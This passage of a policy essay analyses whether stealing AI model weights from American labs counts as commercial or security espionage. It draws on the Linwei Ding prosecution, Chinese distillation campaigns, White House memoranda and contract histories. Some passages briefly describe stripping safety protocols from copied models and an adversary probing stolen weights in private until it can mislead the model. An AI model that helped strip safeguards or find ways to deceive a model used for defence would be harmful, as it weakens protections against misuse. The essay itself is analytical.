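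The ceiling matters even less to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Comparing the agreement with revenue has become almost meaningless for xAI. The agreement would be a tiny part of the revenue of SpaceX, which owns Grok, but SpaceX earns far more from the government by launching satellites. Whether SpaceX looks like a commercial firm or a defense contractor now depends mostly on that launch business.

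A ceiling is also a poor measure of how much military work a lab does. It is the most the Pentagon may pay under one agreement, not what it has paid. It leaves out sales through Palantir and other contractors, later agreements for classified networks, and anything secret. Some of the work is unpaid. Anthropic, for example, committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

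The ceiling also doesn't reflect what a lab stands to lose if it falls out with the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of the agreement. As a litigant, the company has an interest in claiming a large loss, but the claim is plausible because many firms that buy Claude also want to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

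## How American officials describe theft from AI labs

American officials have rarely mentioned the labs' military contracts when discussing the best-known losses of AI technology. They talk about competitiveness and national security, often in the same sentence. The main cases are a Google engineer who copied the company's supercomputer designs and Chinese companies that trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Neither case involved the theft of model weights, so one has to infer how officials would describe a foreign spy service stealing them.

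### The case of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centers. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes how, starting in the spring of 2022, he copied text from internal files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. In about a year he transferred 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages.

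Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to make a supercomputer for AI. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the engineer took, including details of Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a specialized network card. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. They were valuable commercial secrets, but an army could train its models on the same kind of machine.

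Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* records that in February 2025 they raised this to seven counts and added seven counts of economic espionage, which carries a longer maximum sentence. To convict him of economic espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled.

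Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the word "espionage" in the statute's title did not add such a requirement, Courthouse News reported. A person can therefore commit economic espionage without working for a spy service or any government knowing about it. But Law360's *USA v. Ding* notes that Chhabria found it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself.

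At the trial in January 2026, the government argued that Ding had meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping with an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips. He had praised China's AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". His lawyer replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

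On August 20, less than seven months after Ding's convictions, Judge Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage but left the theft convictions in place. Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence that he planned to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that he could have had the plan as early as May 2022, which Chhabria called a "real stretch". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give the government the secrets, and that at most Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

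On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who tried to get GE's fan designs, received 20 years. Ding is appealing.

The acquittal makes the case a poor test of American espionage doctrine, which is about what states do. Chhabria read the evidence as showing that Ding was an entrepreneur who hoped to sell to the Chinese state, and that no state had spied on Google. Su Bin also stole for money, but he worked with Chinese military officers. Officials' statements about Ding before August are still useful because the officials believed they were describing a theft for China's benefit.

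### What officials said about the harm

John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said after the verdict that Ding had put American "technological leadership and competitiveness at risk". Roman Rozhavsky, who ran the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government" and spoke of a threat to "economic and national security". Sanjay Virmani, of the bureau's San Francisco office, also mentioned both economic and national security harm. FBI Director Wray had used similar wording in 2024, warning that such thefts can have "devastating economic and national security consequences", according to GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google’s trade secrets*.

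The best wording came from Craig Missakian, the U.S. attorney in San Francisco, who promised to protect American technology from foreign interests that seek "an unfair competitive advantage while putting our national security at risk". He described the competitive advantage as the thieves' goal and the danger to national security as a consequence, which is consistent with calling the theft commercial espionage. His wording is also close to that of the 2015 agreement with China, which forbids hacking meant to give companies "competitive advantages".

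None of the four officials who spoke after the verdict mentioned a weapon, an army or Google's government contracts. They had little reason to mention the contracts, since Google's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office came two years after Ding's uploads. Prosecutors also did not have to prove that Google worked for the government.

Officials sometimes identify a victim by its military work. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned a Russian broker of zero-day exploits, which are techniques for using unfixed software flaws. The department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says that an employee had stolen eight exploits from "a U.S. defense contractor". The department may have used that phrase only to avoid naming the company.

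In October the department used the same law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, against Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in startups. The law applies to significant thefts of trade secrets, so Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts did not prevent its use. This time the department's complaint was almost purely commercial. Its spokesman, Tommy Pigott, cited damage to American jobs, businesses and investment, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

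### Distillation and the White House memo

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies.

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training but cannot take a whole model (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Someone who copies a leading model's weights, a file of probably several terabytes, gets the model's full abilities and can modify them. A company can distill a model through ordinary customer accounts, but a weight thief has to break into the lab's systems or find an insider. Toner's examples of thefts that have already happened involve chip technology, research methods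 and training data, but not weights.

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over competitors distilling those models without permission. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Toner describes this as a breach of the terms of service, and therefore a contractual violation. She adds that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as taking trade secrets by improper means.

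In a memo on April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

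The harm Kratsios described was mainly commercial. He conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. But foreign companies could sell products that seemed comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* quotes his warning that copiers could "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models. He was equally worried about losing the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A model without safeguards could threaten national security, for example by helping terrorists, but that danger could come from anyone who used it and would not show that China's army had gained an advantage.

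The Examiner's article says the copiers were "cracking into" American networks, which blurs the difference between distillation and hacking. That difference matters because the 2015 agreement covers only theft by hacking. Breaking a supplier's terms of service may not be theft, and the companies Anthropic named are not the Chinese government. Beijing would have broken the agreement only if distillation counts as theft and the government knowingly supported it. Beijing can no longer easily claim it didn't know, because the State Department reportedly sent it a formal message about the three companies on April 24.

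Members of Congress put more weight on security. The day before Kratsios issued his memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill describes attacks that extract a model's abilities as a threat to the "national security and foreign policy interests of the United States". It would require the executive branch to identify the attackers and assess the economic and security consequences. Officials could then restrict exports to the attackers or freeze their assets. They would also have to document any material help from foreign governments, so the bill's sponsors evidently did not assume that the attackers had such help.

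Just Security's article goes further than the officials it quotes, arguing that the copied abilities will pass through military-civil fusion into Chinese military and intelligence systems. This is plausible for any useful Chinese model, but where the technology will end up is little evidence of why DeepSeek wanted it.

### Protection like that given to arms makers

President Trump connected AI theft with military power much more directly on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster so that the United States keeps "technical overmatch" against its adversaries. It also tells the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to help companies secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks".

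The help may include vetting employees, sharing intelligence on threats and "technical support similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the military. The word "similar" suggests that Trump was comparing the labs to military suppliers without classing them as such. The offer is open to "willing" companies and doesn't require a government contract, so a lab that sold nothing to the Pentagon could apparently get the same protection if its technology was advanced enough.

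The same memorandum directs American intelligence agencies to do the kind of work that officials condemn when China does it. It orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American "national security, economic security, and strategic competitiveness". These include chips, training data and models. Collection can mean reading published papers as well as stealing secrets, so the order does not establish that American agencies would take a Chinese lab's weights. Still, a signed presidential document that makes foreign AI an intelligence priority is firmer evidence than Clapper's remarks about glass houses.

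The reference to strategic competitiveness is awkward for Washington. Executive Order 14086 allows agencies to collect foreign trade secrets through signals intelligence only to protect national security, and the memorandum says that agencies must follow existing law. An analyst could therefore study a Chinese model to learn how it might help China's army, but could not pass the model's design to OpenAI to help the company win customers. A Chinese official reading the memorandum might still conclude that Americans no longer separate security from competitiveness. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, gives a similar impression. It lists "U.S. intellectual property, sensitive data, and emerging technologies" together as things potential adversaries are trying to steal, though American officials had accepted the theft of sensitive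 data from OPM.

| Statement | Lost competitive advantage | Lost security or military advantage | Victim's government contracts, in the words quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wray on Ding, 2024 | Yes | National security, unspecified | Not mentioned |
| Eisenberg on Ding, 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Rozhavsky and Virmani on Ding, 2026 | Yes | National security, unspecified | Not mentioned |
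| Missakian on Ding, 2026 | Yes | National security, unspecified | Not mentioned |
| Kratsios's memo, 2026 | Yes | Arguable, through stripped safeguards | Not mentioned |
| House bill, 2026 | Economic effects to be assessed | National security, unspecified | Not mentioned |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Not stated for theft from American labs | Military, from the memorandum's overall aim | Labs appear as suppliers, but protection does not depend on it |
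| Pigott on Ding's network, 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Not mentioned |

Clapper called the OPM breach ordinary espionage, but none of these officials described theft from an AI lab that way. The order to collect foreign AI comes closest to doing so, because it implies that other governments' spies have good reason to be interested in American labs.

### How the military argument affects the thief's motive

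A prosecutor can stress the military danger of a theft without weakening the case, because a stronger military counts as a benefit to a foreign state. The same argument can weaken a diplomat's claim that China broke a norm. If Chinese intelligence officers stole a model's weights to plan air strikes, their purpose would be one that American officials accept in their own agencies' work. The US government could still complain of the damage and the crime, as it did over the F-35 files, but it would have trouble calling the theft commercial espionage.

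American officials can avoid the difficulty by distinguishing the thief's aim from the result. A Chinese company might copy an American model to sell a cheaper chatbot, and the Chinese army might later find the chatbot useful. The motive would be commercial even though the harm was partly military. Similarly, the Pentagon's use of Tolkachev's documents served a security purpose even if it later helped contractors' exports. Missakian's statement fits this explanation.

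The explanation is less convincing when officials cite military-civil fusion as evidence that China's military will benefit. If Beijing deliberately directs civilian technology to its forces, military use is one of its aims, and China can say that it was spying for its national security. Washington would then need the strict rule on mixed motives, under which any intended commercial benefit makes a theft commercial espionage. Under that rule, officials could still stress the danger to the armed forces, as long as they also had evidence that China intended to give its companies an advantage.

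Ding's prosecutors had plenty of evidence that he wanted his company to succeed but too little that he wanted to help the Chinese state. If the Chinese army had ordered a supercomputer built on Google's designs before he began copying files, the economic espionage charge would have been much stronger, and the theft would have looked more like security espionage.

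## Whether a government contract makes an AI lab a security target

If the Chinese army stole an American lab's weights, Beijing could defend the theft in terms that Washington uses for its own agencies. The labs work for the Pentagon, and American spies go after their rivals' military suppliers. Spelled out, the defense has four premises:

1. The United States accepts spying on private firms for security purposes.
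2. AI labs supply the American military.
3. A rival that takes their models to assess or match that military capability has a security purpose.
4. Commercial benefit on the side does not change the classification.

If all four conditions hold, stealing the weights can be security espionage. The United States could still complain about the damage and prosecute the thieves, but it could not accuse China of breaking a norm.

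Very little has been published on this question. People who write about spying on AI labs mostly want to prevent it, and seldom ask whether a foreign government would be breaking a norm by doing it. Much of the writing on the norm dates from before the labs had military customers. The best objections therefore come from American doctrine rather than a published debate.

### Spying on private firms

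Executive Order 14086 lets American agencies take private trade secrets to protect national security, and the NSA took source code from Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a foreign policy research institute, describes a "tacit recognition" by Obama and Xi in 2015 that state hacking for national security was still expected between their two countries.

This evidence is limited because most of it concerns what Americans allow themselves to do. Serving officials have almost never said that a foreign intelligence service may legitimately take files from an American company to arm its own country's forces. Clapper came closest, with his remark about glass houses. Officials can also easily deny a tacit understanding when it becomes inconvenient.

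An official who says that American spies may take a Chinese company's secrets for security purposes, but that Chinese spies may not take an American company's, has to identify a relevant difference between the companies. The obvious candidate is independence, since Chinese firms must help their government when it asks, while Anthropic took its own government to court. But the 2022 order does not limit the collection of trade secrets to entities that a foreign government controls, although it mentions them. The NSA also broke into Huawei without waiting for proof that the company had ties to the army.

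The premise that a government contract makes an AI lab a security target therefore accurately describes the rule American agencies follow, and by reciprocity the same rule applies to everyone else. There is much less support for the claim that Washington has conceded any of this.

### Labs as military suppliers

The obvious objection to calling the labs military suppliers is that they sell little to the military. Anthropic's 2025 agreement is capped at $200 million, while Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

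The product is not especially military either. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the company's government application "typically receives new Claude models shortly after their commercial release". The Pentagon also buys trucks and office software designed for other customers, and few people would argue that this entitles a foreign spy service to steal their designs.

The revenue figures are beside the point because they measure a company's dependence on the army, not the reverse. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model". The model was Anthropic's Claude, and Michael had a strong incentive to play down the company's importance, which makes his remark more believable. According to The Intercept, the tools now running on the military's classified networks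 are based on the prototypes that the four labs agreed to build in 2025.

Even the judges who upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic assumed that Claude did military work. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from "performing national-security functions" that the Pentagon considered necessary.

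A more serious problem is that the weights are general-purpose. A model that helps commanders combine intelligence and find targets is closer to a radar than to a truck, since its blind spots affect what American forces can see. But the same weights are also used to write software and answer customers' questions. As with Boeing, no one can tell which of a lab's files are military just from knowing that it supplies the army.

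Some weights have a mainly military or intelligence use. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the company built these models exclusively for such customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the models are better than ordinary Claude at understanding intelligence documents and at certain languages and dialects. Claude Gov is roughly comparable to the Navy's P-8, a military aircraft derived from an airliner, though how far its weights differ from ordinary Claude's is not public.

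### What a rival would want the weights for

A foreign government has good reason to find out what American models can do. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects China to follow American AI development closely because doing so is in its strategic interest (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). American agencies could collect the same kind of information about China under the first objective in the 2022 order, which covers foreign military capabilities.

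Yet an intelligence service can assess a model without stealing its weights. It can open an account and ask questions, as the Chinese companies that distilled Claude did millions of times. Stealing the weights gives it the model itself, which is much more than knowledge of what the Americans have, so the claim that it was only assessing the model sounds like a pretext.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes a related difficulty with spying on a rival's progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he says there is "a fine line" between monitoring that progress and "stealing secrets to get there first". He worries that such spying could make a crisis worse. He is not trying to distinguish commercial espionage from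 security espionage, but the fine line he describes makes that distinction harder to draw.

But an account gives access only to models that are on sale, with the lab's safeguards in place and the lab watching. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the greater danger is the theft of "internal models" that a lab is still testing or uses only for its own research. Ordinary customers can't use Claude Gov either. An army that had the weights of a model used by American analysts could test the model in private, as often as it liked, until it found ways to mislead it. It might learn how to disguise a missile battery so that the model overlooked it. The Air Force used Tolkachev's radar documents in much the same way.

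Matching the capability is also a security purpose. American rules do not distinguish between copying a weapon and countering it, and wanting a better model for planning operations is an ordinary aim for an army. The premise is therefore true, but only on the condition that the rival has a military aim, which makes it close to a definition. It doesn't establish that a particular thief had that aim. Someone who steals a fighter's radar files is probably interested in fighters, but someone could steal Claude for almost any purpose.

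### A working product or information about one

A more radical objection to treating weights like weapon designs is that weights are a finished product. RAND, a research organization that works extensively for the American government, described them in 2024 as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Stealing them is therefore closer to stealing an aircraft than to stealing its blueprint. Clapper accepted the OPM breach because the intruders had only collected information. One could argue that a spy who steals weights and uses them has done more than that, and is more like someone who hijacks a shipment of missiles.

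Thefts of weapon designs have also gone beyond gathering information, because states often steal designs to build from them. China used what it took from American contractors to develop its own systems, and an Air Force officer reportedly built hardware from Tolkachev's blueprints. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that stolen designs probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb.

American texts contain no test based on how much work a thief has left to do. The 2022 order refers to trade secrets and the 2015 agreement to intellectual property, and a lab's weights can be both. Stealing weights also differs from hijacking because the lab still has its weights afterward.

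The remaining difference is one of degree, but it is large. China needed factories, materials, engines and years of work to turn stolen files into a fighter. It could use stolen weights with suitable computers and people who know how to run them, so the damage would come sooner.

Investigators would also find it harder to work out afterward what the theft was for. A fighter program has a factory and a customer, and foreign intelligence services can watch both. A file of weights could go to an army and ten companies in the same week. If one of those companies distilled the stolen model into a smaller one, its product would not contain the stolen file. The ease of using weights does not put them outside the doctrine, but it removes much of the evidence investigators have relied on to apply it.

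Labs also have something more like blueprints, namely the methods that let them train a model with less computing power. Another RAND report calls these algorithmic insights and separates them from weights. Because of such insights, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across the language models the report discusses, which were released between 2012 and 2023. A lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but the insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories.

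A thief who took only these training methods would still have to train a model, much as China still had to build an aircraft. If the difference between products and information mattered, stealing the methods would be easier to defend as espionage than stealing weights, but that difference has little to do with whether a spy steals for an army or a company. Training methods are no more military than the models they produce, and usually less military than Claude Gov.

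### Commercial benefit on the side

The last premise depends heavily on the words "on the side". The Pentagon's contractors may have sold more fighters abroad because of Tolkachev, but that was a by-product of arming the Air Force. General-purpose weights have a commercial use as immediate as their military one. The Cipher Brief expects stolen models to strengthen both China's armed forces and its economic competitiveness. It describes a "take and transfer" method in which Chinese companies would distill a stolen American model into smaller ones and offer similar abilities at much lower prices.

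A government that gives its companies such a model should expect them to sell it. The wording of the 2015 agreement favors the strict rule on mixed motives, which condemns a theft if the state intended any commercial benefit. If that rule is right, the premise is false for many of the thefts that people worry about.

The premise holds if it is limited to benefits that a state foresaw but did not seek, like the contractors' exports after Tolkachev. A benefit the state sought would be harmless only under the lenient rule, or under the main-purpose rule if the military aim clearly mattered more.

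Neither government has settled which rule applies. The Carnegie Endowment notes that neither president explained where hacking for security ended and hacking for profit began. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought this vagueness had created a "grey zone" where violations are hard to demonstrate, and it found "fairly limited evidence" of Chinese intrusions that obviously broke the terms (CNAS (2018)). Clapper described the promise as extending to China's defense industries, but that does not help much here, because he too was talking about theft for economic purposes.

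The argument works once the last premise is narrowed in this way, but its conclusion is more modest than it first appeared. It applies only when a state takes a lab's models for its own forces and does not intend its companies to profit. A Pentagon contract does not, on this argument, make everything in a lab a legitimate target.

### Five thefts

The argument is easiest to make when the stolen weights never leave the foreign military. Suppose a Chinese army unit copies a model that American commanders use and runs it only on a closed military network. That would be security espionage under all three rules on mixed motives. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese military already uses American models that anyone can download, so the military purpose would also be credible.

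The 2015 promise concerns theft carried out "with the intent of" helping companies, so a state that steals weights for its army and decides two years later to give them to a company may not have broken it. This gap is probably less useful for AI than for aircraft. A fighter design is valuable for decades, while Michael said that the leading AI model changes every month, or perhaps every week. Weights stolen two years earlier would not be worth much to a company trying to win customers. If a company received them within weeks of the theft, American officials could reasonably doubt that the army had ever been the only intended user.

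The case is harder if the spies pass the weights to a company that sells to both the public and the army. This resembles the stolen engine core that could power a fighter and an airliner, but the aircraft company would need years to develop and certify its airliner, while the AI company could sell the stolen model almost at once. A ministry that gave the company the weights without conditions would struggle to claim that it had not intended those sales.

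The theft would therefore be commercial under the strict rule. It would probably be commercial under the main-purpose rule too, unless there was good evidence that the army had asked for it. The ministry could improve its position by giving the weights only to a closed team working on a military contract, though outsiders would find it very hard to check whether the weights had stayed with that team.

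Whether an AI lab without a government contract is a commercial or a security target depends on what the thief wanted. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned military use, as The Intercept notes. If a foreign army had stolen the company's model weights in 2023 because it expected the technology to matter in war, its purpose would have been military even though OpenAI's product officially was not. The army's expectation would also have been correct, since OpenAI dropped the ban and then agreed to work for the Pentagon.

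Several writers think intelligence services will want the labs' secrets whatever contracts the labs have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world ("Lock Down the Labs," in *Situational Awareness*). Pruet, Makanju and two other OpenAI employees expect AI to change the balance of power, including how states deter each other and project force (*AI and International Security*, 2026).

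A rival might also think the American government could take over a lab's technology in an emergency. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the company's stock-market filing lists nationalization as a risk to investors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

If a technology's possible military use were enough to justify stealing it, China could defend almost any theft from an American technology company. The state's reason for the theft matters, not whether its army might eventually find the technology useful. If the lab has no government contract, evidence of a military purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as orders from an army unit or the network where the model ended up.

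A security purpose also does not excuse everything a foreign service might do inside a lab. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They may well be right about how states would behave, but damaging a lab's models is not collecting information, and it would need a different justification from the one that covers copying them.

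A theft limited to records of how the Pentagon uses a model is a much simpler case. A briefing on military missions or a log of analysts' questions is valuable to a foreign spy because of what it reveals about the American government. The case is close to that of KeyPoint, the private company that held clearance files for OPM. It should make no difference whether the records are at the Pentagon, a cloud company or the lab.

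The only complication is that these records could also include commercial secrets, such as what the labs tell the Pentagon about their future models. If a spy gave this information to a Chinese competitor to help its business, that part of the theft would be commercial.

The remaining case is the reverse, in which the NSA would be stealing the weights of a Chinese lab's unreleased model. It would have less reason to steal released models, because leading Chinese companies increasingly let anyone download them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has stolen such weights, but it would have a motive. According to AI Frontiers, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were caught off guard when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and cheap model in January 2025. Trump's 2026 memorandum has since made foreign AI an intelligence priority.

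If the NSA stole a Chinese lab's model weights to estimate what China's army could do with them, the 2022 order would allow the theft whether or not the lab had a military contract. American officials could then hardly insist that an American lab is a legitimate target for China only if it has such a contract.

The difficulty would begin when the NSA wanted help understanding a Chinese model it had taken. The people who know most about such models work at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some of OpenAI's engineers already work inside the military. The NSA could show them the model for a security purpose, just as the Air Force used Tolkachev's documents to change what its contractors built. But an engineer who saw a better training method could not easily forget it when he went back to commercial work, so American companies could gain an unintended competitive advantage. The United States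 would then have much the same problem that Americans complain about in China, which can't keep its army's secrets away from its companies.

### Arnold and the labs as strategic sites

Arnold comes closest to saying outright that AI labs belong on the security side. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he writes that labs working toward advanced general AI "are not just commercial entities, like pharmaceutical firms", and compares them to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs.

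Arnold never mentions the labs' contracts. His reasons are that the technology could give a country military and economic superiority, and that rival intelligence services already treat the labs as strategic targets. Much of his evidence comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the firm Gladstone AI. The report asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Arnold thinks China can probably already access model weights, but he doesn't identify any that it has stolen.

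He is writing about regulation, not about what foreign spies may fairly steal. He wants the government to treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and to require audited data centers and security clearances for staff. In the same article he cites Amodei's concern about Chinese "industrial espionage", but he doesn't ask whether that label fits a site of "strategic national importance".

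If Arnold's description is right, it is harder for Washington to complain that spying on the labs breaks a norm. A foreign government could agree that the labs are strategic sites and give that as its reason for spying on them. Making the labs' weights state secrets would strengthen its case, because the weights would then be the American government's secrets as well as a company's.

But a lab's strategic importance doesn't determine whether it is a security target, as Arnold's own comparison with nuclear facilities shows. American officials classified the theft of Westinghouse's nuclear plant designs as commercial because they thought the Chinese army had taken them to help a Chinese competitor. They did not consider how important nuclear plants are to the country. If the army had wanted the same drawings to plan an attack on an American power station, the purpose would have been military.

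### The same weights with and without a contract

Anthropic's recent history can be used to test what a contract adds. Suppose two teams of Chinese army hackers independently copy the weights of the same commercial Claude model to help plan military operations, one in January 2026 and the other that November. In January, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. By November, the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, and its deadline for moving the remaining classified work to other suppliers had passed. If a contract decided the classification, the first theft would be security espionage and the second would be commercial, even though the same army stole the same file for the same purpose.

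It is also hard to say when Anthropic was a military supplier. According to SiliconANGLE, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business began offering Claude to intelligence and defense agencies in November 2024, eight months before the Pentagon announced its own agreement with Anthropic. After their break in February 2026, American forces reportedly used Claude in the bombing of Iran, and the NSA began to deploy Mythos.

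Under Anthropic's reading of the formal designation, a company that builds missiles could keep using Claude outside its Pentagon contracts, but the courts have not resolved the dispute. A foreign spy trying to follow a rule based on contracts would therefore need expertise in American law.

Anthropic's attitude to intelligence work did not change much in the meantime. In the statement explaining which uses it refused, Anthropic said it supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

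The contract did make a difference to the second team. A thief who copied Claude in January could study a model that American commanders were using and might learn how to mislead it, but by November they had apparently replaced it. One possible military purpose for the theft had therefore become much less plausible. The army still wanted a better model for its own planners, which is also a security purpose.

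Beginning or ending a contract therefore does not turn the same weights from a commercial target into a security target or back, but it does change how likely it is that a thief wanted them for a military reason. The contract is useful evidence of purpose, as timing was in the 2014 indictment. If hackers copied a model and the government's settings just after the model arrived on the military's classified networks, they were probably interested in the military. If they took a commercial model shortly before a Chinese company launched a suspiciously similar product, the lab's Pentagon contract would do little to justify the theft as military espionage.

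Stealing a general model is weaker evidence of interest in American military or intelligence work than stealing a version built for government agencies. Most thieves who want Claude would want it whether or not the Pentagon was a customer, so finding a contract should only slightly change an investigator's view of the motive. Anthropic built Claude Gov only for agencies, so stealing its weights would suggest such an interest even after those agencies had stopped using it.
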